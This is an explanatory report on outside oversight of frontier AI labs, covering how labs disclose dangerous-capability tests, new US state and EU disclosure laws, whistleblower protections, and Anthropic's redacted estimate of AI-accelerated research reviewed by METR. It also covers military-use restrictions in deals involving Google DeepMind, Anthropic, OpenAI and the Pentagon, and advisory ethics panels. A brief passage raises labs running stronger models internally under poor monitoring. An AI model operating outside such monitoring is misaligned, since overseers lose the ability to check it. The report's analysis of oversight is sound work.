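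Readers of a system card also need to know how many questions a test included, because a percentage alone doesn't show how precise the score is. Suppose a lab says that a score below 65 per cent would rule out serious danger, and its model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The usual margin of error for a sample that size is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true rate could well be above 65 per cent. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points, so the true rate is probably below 65 per cent.

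If publishing even these answers would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the lab leave them out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This is much like the second rung of Navaie's disclosure ladder, but it adds the checker's opinion.

STREAM grades how well a lab reports a test, not how good the test was, so a lab could score well by describing a poor test perfectly. A checklist also would not expose deliberate fraud, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests, unless someone had access to the thing being tested.

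### What the Transparency Index adds

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than dangerous abilities. The average score in its December 2025 edition was about 41 out of 100. The previous year's average was 58, but the criteria were looser then. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, so each disclosed less than half of what the researchers looked for.

For example, a company can earn a point by naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* names OpenAI's GPTBot and describes the file that owners can edit to block it. The criterion rewards the explanation, but checking whether GPTBot always obeys the file would take a different kind of study.

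The score also misses work inside the lab, because it centres on each company's main released model. A company could disclose everything about that model while running a stronger one internally with poor monitoring. STREAM has the same limit when labs use it only for the reports they publish at release, so checking internal use falls mainly to embedded evaluators and regulators.

### What the law requires

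By the end of 2026, at least three American states and the European Union had adopted rules that make some of these voluntary disclosures mandatory. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. The table compares the rules in California, New York and the EU.

| | What a lab must publish | What it may leave out | Status |
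|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, on lines close to California's | Broadly the same | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
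| EU code of practice | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act, whose rules on these models the Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

California's law places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The rule helps with reconstructing events after a disaster. It does less beforehand, because the developer decides what counts as a trade secret and no outsider has to agree. METR's statement about Anthropic's redactions gave readers more information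 than the law requires, because its writer had read the missing text and could judge whether it mattered.

California, New York and the EU all accept commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold information, so the public cannot use their rules to tell whether a company is withholding out of caution or self-interest. Regulators get more information. Companies that sign the European code must give the EU's AI Office their full model reports, with only the redactions that national security law requires. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. California exempts the individual reports from public-records requests, so a regulator may know of an incident long before the people it affected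 do.

Independent checking is also starting to enter the law. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the European code requires qualified external evaluators to test models, and that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A lab could reasonably claim to comply after giving an evaluator a few days with a programming interface.

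### Staff who report concerns

Evaluators find what they know to look for. Employees often know where the problems are, but they risk their jobs by telling anyone. OpenAI bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection to anyone who reports in good faith. The company also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, and in April 2024 it opened a 24-hour anonymous hotline. But its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and those teams work for the people a report might embarrass.

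AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, nevertheless judged OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. At the time, Anthropic had a public policy for reporting breaches of its safety commitments, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy.

SB 53 legally protects California employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions would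 not help an economist whose unflattering paper is never approved, because blocking a paper rarely poses such a danger or breaks the act. Most of the disputes about withheld research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were of this kind.

Such people could turn to embedded evaluators, but OpenAI's terms make this awkward. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But an assessor must already know whom to ask for, so this does little for a nervous engineer who wants to speak first.

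### A claim to be below the threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good case for comparing these safeguards. Among other things, it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters because a lab whose AI builds the next AI could advance faster than its safety work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

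METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

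Suppose, to keep things simple, that the danger threshold is exactly a factor of two. Each audience could then justifiably believe the following:

| | With the lab's report alone | With the evaluator's review | With the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The lab thinks it is below two, by an unknown margin | The figure is close to two and may be above it | The same, with more confidence if several experts agree |
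| Researchers | Public scores of released models are consistent with the claim or not | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Whether the calculation is right, and whether another method gives a different answer |
| Regulators | The lab has made a statement it can be held to | There is reason to demand the unredacted version | Whether the lab described its position fairly, and whether to act |
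| Evaluator | No more than other researchers | Its own conclusion, as far as its access allowed | Whether other experts find mistakes in its work |

Publishing the full data would give rivals information they very much want, including details of computing, staffing and unreleased models' scores. It also might not settle the question. In a separate assessment in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to combine them.

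A review is worth more when the lab cannot suppress it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of a lab's claims to be below a threshold are true, and that an evaluator endorses 90 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that a claim is true from 80 to about 95 per cent, while public disagreement lowers it to 33 per cent.

Now suppose the lab commissions reviews for only half of its claims and can veto their publication, which it does whenever a review is unfavourable. An endorsement still means a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true. But when no review appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the lab suppressed one or never asked for one, and the chance that the claim is true falls only to 71 per cent. The veto therefore hides most of the bad news. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk assessments in October, whereas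 Transluce's results on OpenAI's internal-only models will stay out of public view whether they are good or bad.

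## Military-use restrictions written into corporate deals

Outside evaluators can tell the public how dangerous a model is, but they can't control who buys it or how the buyer uses it. Some labs have tried to do so with use restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a technology, such as weapons. DeepMind's founders asked for one when they sold their company to Google, and Anthropic put two into its terms for the American military. Employees and the public often have to rely on such terms because they can't watch the customer.

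### The parts of a use restriction

Imagine a small company that makes software for spotting people in aerial video. It sells itself to a much larger company on condition that nobody will use the software to aim weapons. The value of that condition depends on six questions:

- Whom does it bind? If it binds only the small company, the larger one's sales staff can still license the software to an arms maker.
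- Which uses does it forbid? A ban on aiming weapons might not cover software that tells an officer where people are and leaves the aiming to him.
- Who can enforce it? Somebody needs both the legal right to sue and a reason to do so.
- Who can amend it? If the two companies can change the contract by agreement, the larger one can do it alone once it appoints the smaller one's directors.
- What follows a breach? The buyer might have to pay damages, give up the software or merely apologise.
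- Can outsiders read it? If not, employees and journalists cannot tell whether a particular sale breaks it.

A ban on all military use sounds stricter than a ban on aiming weapons, but it gives less protection if nobody can enforce it.

### DeepMind's promise from Google

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London lab, in January 2014. TIME reported ten years later that DeepMind's leaders had secured a promise that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, describes the promise as covering military or weapons purposes instead. When Perrigo said that Hassabis had signed a contract containing the promise, Hassabis answered without disputing this. Because Hassabis negotiated the sale, his answer is good evidence that Google made some such promise. It is weaker evidence that the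 promise was legally binding, because people often don't correct an imprecise word in a question.

One contract from the sale has been reported, but its text is not public. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson cites a person familiar with the deal who said that both companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. The agreement put an ethics board in charge of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that people can, that DeepMind might build. Hodson does not mention a military clause, so the promise about weapons could be in that agreement, in another document, or in no document.

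Neither company has published the terms, so the public cannot answer most of the six questions, such as whether the promise covered Google's customers as well as Google, what counted as DeepMind's technology, or who could have gone to court over it. Perrigo writes that the pledge "is no more", but it is unclear whether the companies cancelled it, let it lapse or broke it. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a similar promise today.

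The secrecy also caused confusion at the time. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether the purchase was connected to the seven robotics companies Google had bought the previous December, one of which held military contracts. They could not rule out that Google just wanted a better search engine.

Google could have published the sentence forbidding weapons without revealing the price or other commercial details. Publishing it would not have helped a criminal attack anyone or a rival lab build a model, so none of the public-spirited reasons for withholding research applies. Keeping it private mainly protected Google's freedom to change course without anyone comparing its actions with what it had agreed to.

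### Project Maven, the AI principles and the weapons pledge

In 2018, Google employees wrote an open letter objecting to Project Maven, under which Google was building AI for the Pentagon to analyse drone video. The letter, quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), described the system as a surveillance engine that would detect vehicles and other objects and track their movements. The employees asked Google to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The 2014 promise concerned DeepMind's technology, so it may not have applied to Maven, which was a Google project.

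Google then published AI principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the letter had asked for, because Google could still sell software to the military for payroll, logistics or network defense. Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that year, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles.

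DeepMind separately signed a pledge in 2018 against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human making the decision, as GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* notes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised the pledge. DeepMind's founders also signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research. Signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using these weapons, and not to support anyone else who did.

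The three commitments would apply differently to a drone that finds a vehicle but fires only if an officer approves. If the press reports are accurate, the 2014 promise would forbid using DeepMind's technology in it. Google's principles would probably forbid it too, because the software directly helps to injure people. The pledge would allow it, since an officer makes the decision. But the pledge binds its signers personally, so a change in Google's policy does not release them.

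Nobody outside Google could enforce any of the commitments made in 2018. Google wrote its principles, interpreted them and could rewrite them whenever it liked. Breaking them was risky because employees were ready to protest, and Google had just seen how much trouble that could cause.

### How DeepMind's technology reached military customers

DeepMind worked with considerable independence for some years after the sale. TIME reports that its leaders tried and failed to secure more autonomy in 2021, and that Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain, in 2023. Google's AI principles had long since replaced the ethics board agreed in the 2014 deal. Google's cloud business meanwhile bundled DeepMind's AI into products it sold to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense.

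In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to investigate claims that armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud. They also wanted DeepMind to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them out in future. Three months later, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that Google had done none of this.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound cloud customers. Both statements could be true even if an army was using DeepMind's models to choose targets, because DeepMind would not have designed the targeting system and the army would be violating terms that still bound it.

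Google told TIME that Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel, was for government ministries using its ordinary commercial cloud and was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Its acceptable use policy also forbids using its products for violence that can cause death or serious injury. But several Google workers said that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what government customers do and may be unable to check whether they follow the policy.

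By then the original restriction had lost much of its effect, though no one had announced a change. DeepMind's leaders had wanted to control what happened to the technology, but after the reorganisation they could answer mainly for their own division's conduct, while another division handled sales.

### Why Google removed the exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles without the earlier bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reports two main reasons for the change. Few companies had such technology when Google wrote the old principles, but by 2025 anyone could get capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones. Hassabis also thought that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values were under threat. He told Axios that Google was "duty bound"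 to help where it was uniquely able to, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks.

Hassabis added that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although some countries were building them. When Perrigo asked him two months later whether he had compromised, he said no. He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google would continue to respect international law and human rights.

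He is partly right that nothing had changed. The 2018 principles already let Google build technology that might cause harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, as TIME had pointed out. But those principles also ruled out certain weapons and kinds of surveillance. A company that has ruled something out in advance does not have to weigh its benefits when a large customer asks for it. Without the exclusions, Google has to weigh each case, and it usually does so in private.

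The argument from availability has some merit. Google prevents little harm by refusing to sell a model to an army that can download one almost as good. Withholding a finding is likewise less useful when others can soon rediscover it. But the argument applies best to standard products, and it also weakens the claim that democracies need Google's help. Hassabis answered this by distinguishing commodity models from the special work that Google does best, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. Neither of these requires building a weapon designed to injure people, so Google could have done both under its 2018 principles.

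His point about geopolitics is a better reason for changing the rules. Someone who refused to build weapons in a peaceful decade might reasonably reconsider when an ally is invaded, and a promise that can never change may do harm if its makers misjudged the future. But Google decided on its own that circumstances had changed enough, and it stood to earn money from changing the rules.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

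In late April 2026, reporters learned that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. Critics said it could allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans with few enforceable limits. The agreement mentioned limits on such uses but phrased them with "should not", which critics read as advice rather than a binding condition.

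Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left because of the agreement and later published an account of his attempt to prevent it. He had collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. He had also written a 25-page document proposing contract terms and a review body to oversee them. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received an evaluation. Senior managers had meanwhile assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

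Turner thinks Google gave up any real ability to judge how the military uses Gemini. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get access only through a programming interface, but Turner guesses that the interface runs on the military's own isolated computers, so Google cannot see the requests. If he is right, Google can hardly apply its test of whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because it will not know how the military is using Gemini.

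He also thinks that people who signed the 2018 pledge and stayed at Google owe an explanation. They could show how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit they no longer hold it, or resign. A signer could reply that supplying an army with a general-purpose model, like selling it trucks, is different from supporting a particular weapon. Turner answers that the Pentagon openly wants autonomous weapons, and that a supplier who agrees not to look at how its product is used is still responsible for what it supplies.

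Turner took part in the argument and lost, and he did not see the negotiations. He infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign over them, but he may be wrong. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and he left Google later in 2026, though no public evidence links his departure to the deal. Turner accepts that the silence about his proposal may have had a legitimate reason. He also notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its internal checks sometimes work.

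Google's stated reasons are the ones Hassabis gave in 2025. He thinks democracies need the best AI, and that a company working with governments can help them use it well. Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that the United States must stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, but argues that Google still doesn't have to accept every use the Pentagon asks for. He says Google could offer the model with restrictions and decline the deal if the Pentagon refused them.

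Nolan reports that DeepMind workers in Britain then tried to use collective bargaining to get what earlier staff had won by petition. Among Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted, 98 per cent backed seeking union recognition, which would cover about 1,000 staff in London. The workers wanted Google to restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google replied that the request was at an early stage and that its employees as a whole had not voted.

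Employees told Nolan they had less leverage than in 2018 because of layoffs and the industry's heavy spending on AI. If Google followed its principles mainly because of employee pressure, it had less reason to follow them as the job market weakened.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic tried to directly restrict how a customer, the Pentagon, used its Claude models. The Pentagon began using them in 2024, according to the court order printed by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

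In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reported. The label is meant for suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

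The government's case rests mainly on who should control the armed forces. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Unlike a president, Anthropic's management does not answer to voters. The limits of contract terms are also unclear. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has to act faster than a person can, and a commander would not want to ask a supplier's lawyers whether that counts as autonomous warfare.

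The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in the short run, but they would have mattered more if the law or the Pentagon's plans changed. What counts as "lawful" can also change. Lawmakers wrote most surveillance law before AI could read millions of messages or purchased location records and draw conclusions about each person, so a practice can be legal only because lawmakers didn't foresee it.

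Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This part of its case concerns Claude's reliability, which a manufacturer knows more about than its customer. A company has no special authority to decide for a country whether such weapons would be wrong even if they worked perfectly, but it can decide what it is willing to sell.

### Two designations and two courts

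The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts. One rested on a defence procurement statute, and a California court temporarily blocked it in March, according to Anthropic's brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). The other rested on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case.

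In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour in the California case. She held that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier but that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless" (quoted in Law & Crime). She found that the government had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government told the appeals court in a filing that this ruling did not affect the other designation, because the two were distinct actions.

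On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

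On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also complained that the secretary had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a technology industry association, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

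By late November, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any lab that sells to a military. Anthropic can write a restriction into a contract, but it will rarely learn of a breach on a classified network. Training the model to refuse forbidden tasks would make the restriction easier to enforce, yet the court treated the possibility that Anthropic might do something like this as the security risk. Military customers may therefore be least willing to accept the restrictions that a supplier can enforce.

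### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline and said it protected the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in the wording OpenAI published, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the ban would shrink if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. Some analysts concluded that the contract had wide loopholes.

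OpenAI also said that it would run its own safeguards on the models and keep staff with security clearances involved. Those arrangements could reveal or prevent a forbidden use even if the contract's wording was weak, but outsiders cannot see how well they work. Turner, who has no reason to flatter OpenAI, still considered its terms stronger than Google's.

The table applies the six questions to the commitments that the public knows most about.

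| | DeepMind's 2014 promise | Google's 2018 principles | Anthropic's Pentagon terms | Google's 2026 Pentagon deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Google; customers unknown | Google | The Pentagon | Critics say the limits bind nobody |
| Forbidden uses | Military use, and by one account surveillance | Weapons meant to injure, and surveillance against accepted norms | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | None that are lawful, on the critics' reading |
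| Who can enforce it | Unknown | Google, under pressure from staff | Anthropic, if it learns of a breach | Apparently nobody |
| Who can amend it | Unknown | Google alone | Both parties | Both parties |
| What follows a breach | Unknown | Protest and bad publicity | Anthropic could stop supplying or sue | Apparently nothing |
| Can outsiders read it | No | Yes | The two bans | Only what reporters have obtained |

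Anthropic's terms do best on most of these questions, but Anthropic still could not prevent the uses it objected to. By early May, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to supply the Pentagon on what Nolan calls similar terms. A supplier can use a restriction to control what it takes part in, but the restriction changes what the customer can do only if the alternatives are much worse or the other suppliers also refuse. Turner hoped that a refusal by Google would lead other suppliers to join it, but he conceded that xAI would have supplied its models anyway.

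A refusal can be useful even if only one company makes it. Because Anthropic fought in public, Americans learned what the Pentagon had asked for and could debate it. If Anthropic had quietly accepted, Americans might have known as little about those terms as they know about DeepMind's from 2014.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once licensed OpenAI's technology to Microsoft only until OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI defended this restriction as a way to stop a single company from owning a technology that should benefit everyone.

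The clause had two strengths that DeepMind's promise seems to have lacked. OpenAI described it publicly, and because OpenAI remained a separate company from Microsoft, it had the standing and motive to enforce the clause. But AGI has no agreed definition, and the board that would declare it oversaw OpenAI, which stood to gain a lot from ending Microsoft's rights.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, which removed some of the conflict of interest. Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so the clause lost much of its force. The public, which the clause was supposed to protect, could not object because it was not a party to the contract.

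### Whether a contract can bind a parent company

One reason for scepticism is that after an acquisition, the buyer owns the company to which it made the promise, and which would have to enforce it. The buyer usually appoints the directors who would have to approve a lawsuit, and it can reorganise the company so that the promise no longer applies. Founders could sue if they signed the contract personally, but they would be suing their employer, perhaps while it still owed them money from the sale. Hodson cites a source close to DeepMind who suggested that Google's parent company had delayed the founders' final payments by two years.

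The founders also lose bargaining power after a sale. Before it, they can refuse to sign, and Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Afterwards, they rely on threatening to leave and take others with them. Hodson thought in 2019 that the loyalty of DeepMind's staff gave Hassabis considerable power over Google. Seven years later, neither that loyalty nor a protest by several hundred employees had kept the military restriction in place.

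The problem gets worse as the technology covered by the contract changes. In 2014, DeepMind's systems would have been easy to list. Gemini is the work of a merged division that uses Google's data and computers, so lawyers could argue at length about whether it is DeepMind's technology.

A medical case shows how such promises fail and how they might hold. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, wrote that the company would never link patient data with Google accounts, products or services. Two years later Google announced it was taking over DeepMind's health division. The hospitals got three days' notice, and to many people the promise seemed broken. But DeepMind told Hodson that no hospital's contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. The hospitals were separate organisations with their own contracts, so a reorganisation inside Google could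 not by itself remove their rights.

This supports the reply to the sceptics, which is that a restriction can outlast a sale if someone outside both companies has the right to enforce it. US property law already allows this for land. A landowner who wants to preserve a forest can give a land trust a conservation easement, a permanent right to stop anyone from building there. Later owners have to respect it, and the trust can sue them if they don't. The easement is in public records, so buyers know about it before they pay.

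DeepMind's founders could have asked for something similar. The contract might have required the ban on weapons to be public, named a charity with the right and the money to sue, and set a fixed penalty for each breach. It could have covered any model that DeepMind's researchers helped to build. Google would have needed the charity's consent to change the terms, and would have had to announce any change. In 2025 Hassabis could have argued to the charity that the world had become more dangerous. The charity might have allowed work on cyber defence but still refused to allow work on autonomous weapons.

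A buyer would resist such terms or offer less money. Google paid $600 million for DeepMind partly for the freedom to use what the lab built, and a seller with weaker prospects could not have insisted on restrictions. A badly run charity might also block useful work for decades, or come under the influence of the company it was supposed to watch. A right to ask a court to modernise the terms would reduce the risk of blocking useful work, and published accounts would help guard against the company's influence.

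Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a charity cannot inspect a classified network the way a land trust can inspect a forest. The military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says that people made the final decisions, but no outside body can check that claim. The contract could require an inspector with a security clearance, who would tell the charity only whether the customer had complied. The Pentagon would have to agree, and in 2026 it rejected far weaker restrictions.

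An outside enforcer would also be of limited use against a government determined to have the technology. Legislators can override a private contract, and officials can penalise a supplier that insists on one, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The reply to the sceptics works best for their original case, in which a lab's commercial owner changes its mind.

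## Ethics panels that can only advise

A company that would never give a charity the right to sue it may still invite outsiders to examine its work and comment. An advisory board can make recommendations but not decisions. It can privately offer expertise the staff lack and warn of trouble early. Companies also hope it will give them legitimacy, since people may trust a decision more if someone without a stake in it has examined it, but that works only if the public knows what the board thought.

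Critics suspect that many companies want the legitimacy an ethics panel brings but not its advice. Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, calls this "ethics-washing". He chaired the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, which made software for British hospitals. The table compares his panel with a council that Google appointed in 2019 and with the AI ethics board of Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras. Axon is included, though it is not an AI lab, because its board advised against a product that the chief executive badly wanted.

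| | DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel | Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Axon's AI ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind | Google | Axon |
| What it could see | Nearly everything in the unit except patients' records | Google did not say | Products still in development |
| Whether it could publish | Yes, without approval | Google planned to publish a summary | Yes |
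| What it changed | Security, the design of an app and work with patients | Nothing | Axon dropped face matching and a social media tool |
| How it ended | Google absorbed the unit | Google dissolved it after nine days | Nine of its 12 members resigned |

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients with sudden kidney damage. To test it, the Royal Free Hospital in London had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients.

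Suleyman chose nine reviewers, many of whom he had never met. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) wrote in its first annual report that its members had not signed non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They had £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and DeepMind had no say in whom they hired. When they spent £59,315, DeepMind increased the budget.

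The panel hired a security firm to examine the app, the code and the data centre. The firm found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published its reports. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health division whether it would consider such an audit. The division replied that it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

The panel also commissioned its own legal advice on the Royal Free's data. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, which left the legal responsibility with the hospital. Britain's privacy regulator ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. According to the panel, the regulator took the same view of DeepMind's role.

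DeepMind acted on much of the advice. For example, it added a warning to Streams for when a phone loses its signal, and set up a group of patients to consult. But in its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order the unit to do something it had promised not to do. DeepMind could not settle that question alone. The panel recommended looking for ways to make public promises hold even if the managers or the owner changed their minds.

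Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. Unlike the hospitals, the panel had no contract to protect it, and it closed. Medical Device Network reports that Google announced no plans to set up a similar panel, or to publish its contracts with the health service as DeepMind had done.

### Two readings of the panel's criticism

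The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks the panelists had reason to show their independence by criticising DeepMind. The company had picked them, so a wholly favourable report could have made them look like hired supporters. The panel itself wrote that it would have failed if people saw its members as "uncritical cheerleaders".

If Mallaby is right, a company that invites scrutiny may get more criticism than it deserves, which would discourage others from doing the same. Huppert similarly complains that journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they sometimes took the panel's criticisms as signs of something much worse that it had left out.

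The other reading is that the panel's purpose was to publish criticism. Suleyman wrote in a foreword to the first report that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us". Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, point out that he wrote this before reading the report. A company can easily ignore private criticism, and praise from reviewers who never find fault means little.

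The reports fit the second reading somewhat better. The panel could easily have looked independent by condemning DeepMind over the Royal Free affair, but it published legal advice in the company's favour. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, accused the panel of avoiding everything DeepMind had done wrong. The second report contains a good deal of praise. In it, the panel warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda unless DeepMind Health explained how it meant to make money, but added that the panel did not believe there was one.

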